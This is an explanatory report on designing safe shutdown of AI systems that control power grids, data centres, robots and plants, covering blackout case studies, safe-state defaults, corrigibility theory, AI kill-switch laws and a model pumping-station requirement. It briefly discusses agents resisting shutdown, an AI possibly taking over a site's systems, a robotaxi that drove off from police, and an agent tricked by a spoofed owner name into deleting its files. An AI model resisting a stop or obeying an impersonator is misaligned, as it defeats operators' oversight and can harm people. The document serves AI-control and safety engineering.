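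ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, describes how the margin disappeared. The measures operators used to damp power oscillations that day also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, close to the voltage at which generators disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

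The disconnections then came quickly:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation tripped around Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW tripped around Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, another 928 MW tripped across five provinces.
- By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing step with the rest of Europe.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage for the next one. Rooftop solar panels disconnected too, so the homes using them drew more power from the transmission grid. But the load on some lines still fell further, and the voltage rose again.

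The three listed trips add up to 2,010 MW, not much more than Britain lost in 2019. In Britain a million customers lost power for 45 minutes, while Spain and Portugal blacked out completely. Their automatic load shedding operated, but ENTSO-E says it couldn't stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting off customers supports the frequency, but it also unloads the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A last-resort system designed for one kind of failure can be useless, or slightly harmful, in another.

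Some trips weren't justified even as protection for the plant. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* found many protection settings that departed from the rules or didn't match what the grid needed. It names no single root cause and assigns no liability. It calls the event the first of its kind and says the technology for its recommendations already exists.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Ride-through** rules require equipment to stay connected through a short disturbance. They reversed earlier practice for small generators. In the United States, the 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, an engineering standard for generators on local networks, required small units to disconnect within 0.16 seconds if the frequency fell below 59.3 Hz. The 2018 edition requires them to stay connected for about five minutes at frequencies well below 59.3 Hz. IEEE 2800 covers inverter-based plants on the transmission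 grid. Each standard is binding only where a regulator or utility adopts it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory US standards, which take effect once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. PRC-024 covers the protection settings of conventional generators, and PRC-029-1 covers ride-through for wind, solar and batteries. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali and Davis, 2026) describes a draft revision of PRC-029-1 that would exempt plants connected through certain direct-current links from having to ride through repeated voltage dips within ten seconds, because those links burn off surplus energy as heat and can overheat. Related standards on planning studies were still going through approval in August 2026, according to Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas.

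Ride-through puts more stress on machines and makes it harder to detect a small generator that is still energizing a disconnected line. After 2019, Britain accepted these drawbacks and raised its small generators' limit on the rate of frequency change from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second.

The same principle applies to an AI that runs a wind farm or a battery. If the AI fails, a conventional controller should take over and keep the plant connected, because disconnecting would pass the problem to the rest of the grid. As in a chemical plant, the AI should have no access to the protection settings.

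Staged load shedding deliberately cuts power to some customers to keep it on for the rest. It also disconnects rooftop solar panels in the areas it cuts off, which reduces the benefit. Engineers have to choose in advance which blocks of customers to disconnect, and keep hospitals out of them. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E recommended updating automatic defence plans to handle fast voltage changes.

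**Controlled islands** are areas that separate from a failing grid and balance their own supply and demand. In 2003, partly by luck, an island in western New York and Ontario survived around large hydroelectric plants, and operators later used it to restore power to its neighbours. A planned island needs enough generation inside its boundary when it separates, and whether it has enough depends on the weather and the time of day. Separating too early also removes support that the rest of the grid may need.

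**Restart capability**, or black start, means keeping some plants that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric stations or plants with their own diesel generators. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Maintaining this capability costs money every year, and a plant may never need it in a real blackout, so its owner has to test it. The computers that coordinate the restart need their own power supply, and so would any AI that helps.

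### When the customers disconnect

Demand can also trip. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a failed surge protector caused a short circuit on a transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, and that the utility hadn't disconnected any of it.

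The data centres had switched to their own batteries and generators, as their owners intended. Some were set to move to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and stay there until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours. The engineers who set up the reconnection attempts and those who set up the dip counters had each made a reasonable choice, but neither group knew about the other's.

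With too much generation, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the local voltage to 7 percent above normal. Neither level was dangerous. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. Bauer (2025), in the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate load points on 25 to 30 substations.

A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, one line fault in Virginia caused about 3,800 MW of demand to disconnect, nearly 4 percent of PJM's total at the time. According to PJM, an initial loss of 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, though these figures add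 up to more than the reported total. The mechanism was the same as in the Iberian event, except that customers disconnected instead of generators. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, attributes the loss to how the data centres ride through voltage dips.

### What NERC and the regulators have done since

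NERC's review asked utilities to model data centres, study how much demand a single fault could remove, and agree how fast a site may reconnect. A later survey found that companies generally lacked processes for any of this. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Its seven "essential actions" include:

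- testing a site at 10 percent above and below normal voltage, if possible, with the computers installed and running;
- repeating the studies when a site changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training;
- giving grid operators a way to send instructions to data centres in an emergency.

Companies had to report on their progress, but NERC can't penalise them for doing nothing.

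FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the July event, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for binding standards. The proposed rules passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

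This first set of standards won't include ride-through, which PJM expects in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM (2026) has asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules from 16 January 2027, with a year's grace for existing sites. Texas already has ride-through rules, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

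The 50 MW threshold may be too high. The load points that disconnected in July 2024 ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. Several of them may belong to one site and count together towards the threshold, but a cluster of smaller data centres with the same backup equipment could disconnect just as suddenly and fall outside the rules. NERC's earlier draft set the threshold at 20 MW.

### Switching off large data centres on purpose

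Someone may one day order large data centre operators to stop an AI system immediately. PJM alone serves about 10 GW of these sites, more than two and a half times what it lost in July 2026. If they all disconnected at once, the disturbance would be larger than any the grid has experienced, and power stations might trip on high voltage or frequency. On the smaller example grid above, with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, losing even 3.8 GW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.475 Hz a second. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that such losses happen in seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond.

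Cutting the power supply from outside could also fail to stop the AI. In Virginia, the data centres disconnected from the grid so that their computers could keep running. If a utility opened the breakers, it would disturb the grid, and the AI would run on diesel until the fuel ran out.

It is better to stop the AI's computation without immediately reducing the site's power draw. Staff can end the AI's programs or cut its network connections at once. They then hold the power draw steady for a while, by running meaningless calculations on the processors or charging batteries, and lower it at a rate agreed with the grid operator. At 200 MW a minute, a reduction of 10 GW would take 50 minutes. The software that controls the power draw has to be separate from the AI, and the site needs to have tested it beforehand.

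If the AI may have taken over the site's own systems, staff can't rely on a smooth reduction. The backup generators then have to be shut down as well, and the grid operator should disconnect sites in blocks, several minutes apart, so that generation and voltage can settle. Regulators who want this option should ask for the studies now, since NERC has already issued an alert telling planners to look for credible events in which many data centres disconnect together. Regulators would also have to decide who may give the order. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* reports that in October 2026 FERC rejected a PJM plan under which some large customers would have accepted cuts ahead of grid emergencies, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority.

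### How far AI runs the grid

Most grid automation isn't AI. Relays trip lines at fixed limits, and a conventional controller adjusts power stations every few seconds to hold the frequency. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. In 2025, California's operator announced a trial of generative AI that reads reports of planned outages for its staff. The French operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents reroute power on a simulated grid by switching lines. There is little public evidence of an operator letting a learned system switch transmission equipment without a person's approval. If a forecasting model is shut down, staff can fall back on older methods.

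Outside the control room, owners of large batteries commonly let trading programs, some based on machine learning, decide when to charge and discharge. Suppose one company's program is discharging 2 GW of batteries on a winter evening, and someone switches it off because it is behaving oddly. If each battery stops by default, the grid loses more power in a second than Britain lost in its 2019 blackout. The batteries should instead reduce their output to zero over, say, 15 minutes, while a simple controller in each one keeps responding to the grid's frequency. If the program was charging the batteries when the grid was short of power, a gradual change prolongs the mistake, so the grid operator needs a way to order a faster one.

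## Deciding on a safe state for a general-purpose AI controller

Someone who knows that a trading program controls batteries can decide what the batteries should do when staff switch the program off. The developer of a general-purpose AI model usually knows much less about what it will control. Anthropic didn't build Claude for Mars rovers, but JPL used it to plan a rover's drives, and another customer might connect the same model to a greenhouse or a hospital lift. It is unclear how a regulator could ask such a developer to define a safe state.

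### The argument that nobody can define one in advance

The case against a predefined safe state goes like this:

1. A safe state belongs to a particular plant and to a fallback that can bring the plant there.
2. A general-purpose controller may run plants that its developer has never heard of.
3. Therefore the developer can't define a safe state for it in advance.

The safe fallback depends on the machine, since a stop that suits a bolted-down robot arm makes a humanoid fall. Some safe states suit a whole family of machines, such as "parked with the brake on" for most road vehicles. A developer can also define what the AI does for any customer when it loses control, such as starting no new work and listing what it has left unfinished, but these steps don't support a patient's weight or cool a reactor.

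The claim that developers don't know the plants is true only of some controllers. *Physical AI* discusses adapting one model to robots with different bodies. Perez writes, citing a survey of agent security, that a single design can adjust a home's locks and ovens, monitor a patient or send commands to industrial controllers. The Yokkaichi controller, by contrast, learned on a simulator of one column, so its developers knew the plant well. Even a general-purpose model usually can't move a valve until somebody installs software that carries its commands there, and that person can find out what the valve is for.

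The developer therefore can't define a safe state alone, but others have the knowledge to do so. The developer could do without that knowledge only if one response were safe in every plant, and the obvious candidate is to do nothing.

### Doing nothing as a universal default

AI researchers have studied doing nothing for a different purpose. They wanted to penalise an AI for needless side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. To measure a side effect, they had to choose a *baseline*, the state of the world to compare with. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

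$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, *d* measures how far the next state has departed from the baseline *s*′, and β sets how much that departure costs. They compared three baselines in tiny simulated worlds:

- **The starting state.** In a toy sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, under two of the three distance measures. A hospital robot trained this way might put patients back to bed.
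- **A world without the AI.** Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed comparing with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that does nothing from the start. With several of the measures, an agent that had earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.
- **Doing nothing for the latest step only.** This version avoided both problems.

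The last baseline comes closest to the question a shutdown raises, because Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. To catch delayed harm, they also compare what would happen later if the agent did nothing from then on. They point out a weakness: if an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

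The problem gets worse when the agent is holding a person. Suppose a robot lifts a patient from a bed, carries them to a wheelchair and sets them down. For simplicity, a patient on the floor counts as 100 points of harm and an unhurt patient as 0. The penalty for each action is the harm that would result if the robot took the action and then did nothing, minus the harm that would result if it did nothing instead, or zero if the difference is negative.

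| Robot's action | Penalty if "nothing" means motors off | Penalty if "nothing" means lowering the patient onto the nearest support |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the patient off the bed | 100 | 0 |
| Carry the patient towards the chair | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the patient halfway | 0 | 100 |
| Set the patient down in the chair | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is switching the motors off, lifting the patient is penalized as much as dropping them, because a robot that went limp after the lift would drop them. Once the patient is in the air, dropping them carries no penalty. The baseline in the right-hand column gives sensible penalties, but it is a fallback designed for patient lifts. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they say this is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

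They also used a perfect model of each toy world to predict the result of doing nothing. A controller without a model of its plant can't do that, and even a good model doesn't settle what doing nothing means for a valve. The reactor in the chemical plant example holds 5 tonnes at 80 °C. Suppose somebody switches the AI off when it is halfway through raising the feed rate. The reaction now gives off 600 kilowatts, but the cooling still removes only 500.

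| What the cooling valve does | Heat removed | Temperature at first | Time to the 95 °C trip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 500 kW | Rises 0.6 °C a minute | About 7 minutes |
| Receives a zero and closes | 0 kW | Rises 3.6 °C a minute | About 2.6 minutes |
| Loses its signal and springs open | 900 kW | Falls 1.8 °C a minute | Never, while it stays open |

The times account for the reaction doubling in speed with every 10-degree rise. In all three rows, the controller has stopped sending useful commands. Even the open valve is safe only if the feed stops too, because cold chemicals react slowly and can build up, then react all at once when the vessel warms again.

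### What the theory of shutdown takes for granted

An AI agent might resist being stopped, and a body of theory covers how to build agents that won't. Most of this theory treats the decision to stop as the hard part and includes little about what happens to the plant.

Soares and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), look for goals that would make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button. A second goal, which takes over after the button press, defines what shutting down safely involves. For a machine, somebody would have to write that goal to suit the plant. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) treats an interruption as a period in which another set of rules chooses the agent's actions. According to Perez's summary, they found that only some learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible. Their approach resembles run-time assurance, and it also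 needs somebody to supply the fallback.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in a small simulated world with an off switch. Using the switch ends the episode and the simulation, so nothing can fall or overheat afterwards. The test therefore can't show any harm from a shutdown.

*Human Control* (2023) calls a human *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever the expected value of letting the agent proceed is negative. This rule is reliable only when shutting down has a value of at least zero. If carrying on with the patient has an expected value of −5, because the robot may bruise them, and cutting the motors has a value of −100, a vigilant human makes things worse by requesting shutdown. *Human Control* therefore adds a third condition, caution, to the agent's obedience and the human's vigilance. It also warns that even an obedient agent can become indispensable to the human.

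The most explicit treatment of a stop as independent of the task is by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They compare the shutdown command to an emergency stop and require that its value not depend on what the AI is doing. If *a* is 1 when the AI shuts down and 0 when it stays on, and *x* is its action on the task, the value of the pair is then a sum:

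$$\nu([a, x]) = \nu_1(a) + \nu_2(x)$$

The difference between shutting down and staying on is ν₁(1) − ν₁(0), which does not depend on *x*. This assumes that a robot loses or gains exactly as much by shutting down while it carries a patient as while it tidies a room. The assumption is false if shutdown simply cuts power to the motors, but roughly true if a fallback lowers the patient safely. It can therefore serve as a requirement on the plant.

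Benavoli and colleagues rank the shutdown instruction above every task, so that no amount of useful work can outweigh it. They would put both "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top of the ranking. These two rules can conflict when a robot is holding a patient over a hard floor, unless something else catches the patient. The paper says its solution works if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state", and gives the example of an autopilot that a qualified pilot can replace. But a qualified pilot may not be enough. Air France 447 crashed after its autopilot disconnected, with three qualified pilots on board. Perez quotes the paper's condition about infrastructure in arguing that regulators should look to safeguards outside the agent.

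A proof that an AI will obey a shutdown command is still valuable, but it makes the shutdown safe only if somebody has also built what the command relies on.

### A default at each connection

The natural place to build it is where the AI's commands reach the plant. Every actuator has an interface, which is the device or software that turns a command into movement. That interface can hold a short record, stored where the AI can't change it, of:

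- how long the interface waits for the next command;
- what the actuator does if none comes;
- how long it can safely go on doing that;
- what takes over afterwards, and who may give the AI control again.

The times below are illustrations.

| Connection | Longest wait | Default | Safe for | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms of a patient lift | 0.1 seconds | Lower the patient onto the nearest support | Minutes, on battery | A nurse frees the patient |
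| Reactor feed and cooling valves | 10 seconds | Close the feed and open the cooling | As long as cooling water flows | An operator decides whether to shut down |
| Valves of a slow distillation column | 2 minutes | Stay in place and sound an alarm | About 15 minutes | A trained operator adjusts them by hand |
| Grid battery | 4 seconds | Reduce output to zero over 15 minutes | No limit | Nothing further |

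The wait uses up part of the process safety time. A patient half a metre above the floor would land in about 0.32 seconds if the arms went limp, so a 0.1-second wait leaves about 0.2 seconds for the arms to start holding the patient. The joints also need to hold their last position under power during the wait, which is itself a default.

The interface should accept the AI's commands only while it holds a permission that expires unless something outside the AI renews it, much as Spot depends on check-ins from an outside computer. Waiting for the AI to go silent isn't enough, because a faulty AI may keep sending commands. Staff can withdraw the AI's authority by letting the permission expire, which works even if the network fails and which the interface can't confuse with a command to stop the plant. The column keeps distilling and the battery stays connected, but the AI no longer controls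 either. To stop the plant itself, staff use a separate command with its own sequence.

This arrangement suits AI agents built on language models. Perez points out that such a model produces only a request, which takes effect when an ordinary program with the right passwords carries it out. Staff can revoke a password, close an account or cut the connection, whatever the model produces. Each of these measures stops commands from reaching a valve. If nobody has set a default at the valve, an administrator who revokes a password may unknowingly be making a decision about a reactor.

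Good defaults also make a mistaken stop less harmful. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If that agent had been running a patient lift with its own safe default, the stranger could have interrupted a transfer but not dropped the patient. Safe defaults allow an emergency button to remain open to everyone, though it is still necessary to check who is withdrawing the agent's authority.

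Some of the records may already exist. According to Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, the positions that valves take when power fails, existing safety functions and the industry's standard machine states may already define how to leave a task, although engineers should check which cases they cover. PackML is one set of standard states, used mainly for packaging machines. OPC Foundation's *6.3.8 PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* has separate commands to hold and to suspend a machine, and distinguishes a stopped machine from one that has completed its work. Engineers use Hold for a problem inside the machine and Suspend for one outside it, such as a blocked conveyor. Neither covers the case where the machine and factory are working normally but the AI has just lost its authority. Gill-Lakhowal also notes that a safe movement can still be unauthorised.

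The developer has a smaller role under this scheme. Its terms of use can forbid customers from connecting the model to an actuator without a record, and it can tell them how late or irregular the model's commands may be. The company that makes the connection fills in the rest of the record, and the plant's owner approves it.

### Leaving a task in stages

A single default safe state may be too crude for a machine that is partway through handling something fragile. Gill-Lakhowal uses a database term to say that physical actions aren't atomic, meaning that they can't be cancelled partway without a trace, as a bank transfer can. If a machine stops halfway through transferring a patient, the patient is left in the air.

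Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, use the same case to argue that withdrawing a robot's authority and physically stopping it are different decisions. They propose leaving the task in six steps:

1. The robot switches to a fallback mode with reduced capabilities and loses its full authority.
2. It slows down and keeps only the autonomy it needs to reach a safe intermediate state.
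3. It reaches that state, for example with the patient back on a support or the load on the ground.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition and the reason.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. After a collision, a breach of a force limit or a sudden move outside its permitted area, it may need an immediate category 0 stop, whatever it is doing.

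The order is sensible, because the patient reaches a support before the robot waits for anyone. But the fallback mode in the early steps has to be independent of the AI if staff no longer trust the AI's judgement, and Eide and Holt don't require this. The exception for force limits is also dangerous in the case that motivates the proposal. A patient who panics and grabs the robot's arm may breach a force limit, and a category 0 stop could then drop them. As with a loaded factory arm, the choice of stop should depend on what the robot is holding.

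Nobody has tested the six steps as a whole. Eide and Holt say they have no empirical validation and no operating data for setting thresholds, and they invite others to supply it. They also give no time limits for the steps and leave open whether withdrawing authority should count as a safety function with its own reliability rating. Gill-Lakhowal suggests starting to test by withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved exit.

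Engineers could work out a time limit for the lift before any such trial. Suppose the journey from bed to chair takes 20 seconds at normal speed, the fallback moves at half speed, and lowering the patient takes 5 seconds. From the midpoint, the robot needs 25 seconds to reach the bed or the chair and lower the patient. If a nurse is leaning over the bed just after the lift, the robot has to go all the way to the chair, which takes 45 seconds including the lowering. The fallback therefore needs power and its own sensors for at least 45 seconds after the AI has lost control.

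### Defaults that interfere with each other

Defaults that are sensible separately can cause an accident together. Suppose one AI runs both the lift and a motorised wheelchair. When commands stop, the lift lowers the patient onto the nearest support and the wheelchair returns to its charger. If the wheelchair is that support and moves at half a metre a second, it would be 2.5 metres away by the time the patient came down.

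The best remedy is to choose defaults that are safe in any order. Here the chair should put its brakes on and stay where it is. With three connections, the defaults could start in six orders, and engineers can check them all, but with eight there are 40,320. Where the order matters, as in a reactor shutdown, the owner should group the connections under one local controller that runs the whole sequence, and that controller, rather than each valve, should hold the record. This grouping should follow the physical links between machines, regardless of which AI runs them.

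Across many sites, as with the trading program's batteries, the defaults also need to be gradual or staggered.

### Work that nobody listed

A record at each interface covers only the interfaces that somebody knows about. Part of the solution is to make any actuator without a record reject all commands from an AI. An agent that found an unlisted pump on the network then could not operate it.

Default states for equipment don't cover work that the AI does through people or other software. Suppose an AI that manages a building has emailed a contractor to drain the sprinkler system on Tuesday, and plans to send a second email to have it refilled on Wednesday. Staff withdraw the AI's authority on Tuesday night. Every valve goes to its default, but the sprinkler system stays empty because nobody sends the second email. Perez notes more generally that stopping an activity in one place may leave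 it running elsewhere.

In practice, an unfinished commitment should be treated like a load in a gripper. Before the AI starts something that needs a later step, it should have to record both steps, with a deadline and a named person, in a log that it can't delete. Whoever withdraws the AI's authority then receives the open entries. The log will miss some commitments, particularly those the AI doesn't recognise as commitments. Limiting what the AI may ask other people to do is more reliable, but it makes the assistant less useful.

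### When only the AI can run the plant

The problem is most serious when no operator or simpler controller can keep the plant under control. A default at the interface then only delays the accident, and the safe-stoppable envelope is empty, meaning there is no state from which the AI controller can be stopped safely.

When only the AI can control a machine, the reason is often how the owner chose to run the plant. A simple controller or a person may be able to control the same machine at lower speed, with larger margins or with more energy, as the operators at Yokkaichi did by using more steam. The owner can then limit the AI to conditions the simpler method can handle and accept losing some of the benefit.

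Dependence on the AI can also build up after an honest assessment. Six operators may know how to run the column by hand when the AI is installed. If one retires each year and nobody trains a replacement, none will be left after six years, but the record at the interface will still list "trained operator adjusts valves" as the fallback. The record therefore needs an expiry date, and the AI should lose its permission to run the plant unless someone shows before that date that the fallback still works. The date should be early enough that an operator who can take over is still there.

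If a plant has no workable fallback in any condition and its failure would hurt people, the owner shouldn't give an AI sole control of it. The owner has to decide this before connecting the AI, because once the plant depends on the AI, switching the AI off causes the harm that the switch was supposed to prevent.

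## Writing and testing a shutdown requirement

An owner who has found a workable fallback has to describe it precisely enough for someone else to check. Laws and bills on stopping AI contain little wording to copy, because most cover the order to stop but not the state the system should be in afterward.

### What lawmakers require after the stop

| Text | Who can stop what | Condition required afterwards | Status in October 2026 |
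|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it | "A safe state", without a definition | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Anyone at the machine can use the emergency stop | No additional risks | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life | None | In force |
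| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Suppliers and agencies can suspend a system after a serious incident | None | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop a large model | None | In a House subcommittee |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers would have needed the ability to shut down their large models | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |

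The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button, or something similar, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. The wording also requires a safe state only of the AI system, so a supplier could argue that a program complies if it closes its files and exits, even if the reactor it was controlling then overheats. Anyone who copies the phrase into a contract should replace "the system" with the name of the plant.

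The Act also requires customers to stop using a high-risk system temporarily if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A customer whose plant can't run without the AI would have trouble obeying, and Article 15 mentions backup plans only as an option for suppliers. Public authorities can order a recall, which includes disabling a system, but they may not use the stop button themselves. If a system doesn't comply with the rules, the authority can give its operator up to 15 working days to act. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

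The Machinery Regulation is more useful on physical hazards. Like ISO 13850, it requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks. It exempts machines from needing an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures that the risk calls for. A manufacturer of a machine with no safe stopped state may be able to use this exemption, but the exemption doesn't specify what to provide instead.

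The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the technology down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after an incident such as ten deaths or the AI's interference with its own shutdown.

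Suppose 300 factories use one of these models to set their valves and the Secretary orders the company to stop it. The company has to notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", but the bill sets no notice period before the model stops. Disobeying an order can cost $20 million a day, and asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. The company therefore has a strong incentive to stop the model before warning the factories. Regulators writing the detailed rules would have to consider moving dependent operations to a backup and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but they could decide not to require anything on either. The bill usually wouldn't apply to the owner of a factory that uses the model.

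A plant owner could also have trouble with the bill's definition of an incident, which includes "interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down. It is unclear whether a patient lift would meet that definition if it delayed the AI's shutdown until the patient was on the bed. The safest design avoids the question by shutting the AI down immediately while a separate controller lowers the patient.

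Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including laws, standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Only three, the EU, Vietnamese and Korean laws in the table, cover an AI system in operation. The other four mostly require suspending a service or its use. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no provision on stopping. The published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying development or release, but not for halting a running model.

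His survey leaves out rules for activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes. For physical plant, those rules are often stronger. For example, American rules on chemical plants require written shutdown procedures whether or not an AI sets the valves. An owner should start from the industry's rules, then add whatever the AI laws require about withdrawing the AI's authority.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

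Perez also examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. After excluding cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, he had 1,213 incidents from 2003 to 2026. In 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was occurring. In most of the other 241, an institution such as a company, agency or court stopped the system. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

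For the 972 incidents without a stop, he asked what was missing:

| Why there was no stop | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use | 506 |
| Somebody would have had to build the technology | 126 |

By contrast, among the 64 physical harms in which a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technical in 51. This seems to support requiring a means of stopping before deployment, since a legal power to stop a machine is of little use if nobody has built a way to stop it.

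The figure is weaker than it looks because only 24 of the 51 cases involved vehicles or robots. Eighteen involved chatbots and similar systems, for instance where a user harmed themselves after a conversation. The breakdown by type of harm also wasn't among the hypotheses that Perez registered in advance.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident independently. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled the disagreements using rules that he registered after previewing 200 incidents. He then checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical causes, which matters most here.

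The database also contains only reported incidents, so it probably omits shutdowns that quietly prevented harm. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a product after the harm is over doesn't count as a stop, so a two-second car crash tends to count as an incident without a stop, even if the maker recalls every car the next day.

None of the study's three main questions covers the condition a stop left the machine in. This omission affects one of the two cases Perez classes as a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a police officer in San Francisco pulled over an empty Cruise robotaxi, which then drove off and stopped farther along the street. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place to stop. Someone watching from the pavement couldn't have told whether the car was resisting the police or carrying out its fallback, which is a good reason to write the fallback down beforehand.

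### A model requirement for a sewage pumping station

A hypothetical pumping station serves a town. Sewage flows downhill into an underground tank with a floor area of 100 square metres, and three pumps lift it to a treatment works. An AI schedules each pump to use cheap electricity. If the pumps stop, sewage keeps arriving, and the tank overflows into a river once the sewage is 5 metres deep. Closing the inlet gate would only make the sewage back up into streets and basements.

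In a storm, 500 litres a second flow in, so the level rises by 30 centimetres a minute. The AI may store sewage up to a depth of 3 metres. If it fails at that moment with the pumps off, the time until the tank overflows is

$$t = \frac{100 \times (5.0 - 3.0)}{0.5} = 400 \text{ seconds}$$

This is the process safety time in the worst permitted conditions. On a dry day, with 150 litres a second flowing in, the process safety time is about 22 minutes, but a requirement based on that figure would fail in a bad storm.

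Each pump moves 300 litres a second, so two can cope with a storm and the third is a spare. The fallback is an electrical relay panel that starts and stops the pumps at fixed levels. The requirement might read as follows:

| Field | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What stops | The AI loses its authority over the pumps and the inlet gate within 2 seconds. The pumps stay available. |
| Resulting condition | The level is below 3.5 metres within 30 minutes, then stays between 1.5 and 3.5 metres. No sewage overflows. |
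| Time allowed | Two pumps reach full flow within 300 seconds of the failure, against a process safety time of 400 seconds. |
| Conditions it must work from | Tank at 3 metres, storm inflow, all pumps stopped, mains power lost and one pump broken. |
| Triggers | A button at the station or in the control room; either of two float switches, at 3.5 and 3.6 metres; or no renewal of the AI's permission for 30 seconds. |
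| Independence | The panel has its own float switches, wiring and battery. Neither the AI nor its supplier can change its settings. |
| What runs afterwards | The relay panel, for 72 hours without staff, including 24 hours on a diesel generator. |
| Restart | After at least 4 hours, a named engineer records the cause, tests the fallback and restores the AI's authority with the level below 2.5 metres. |
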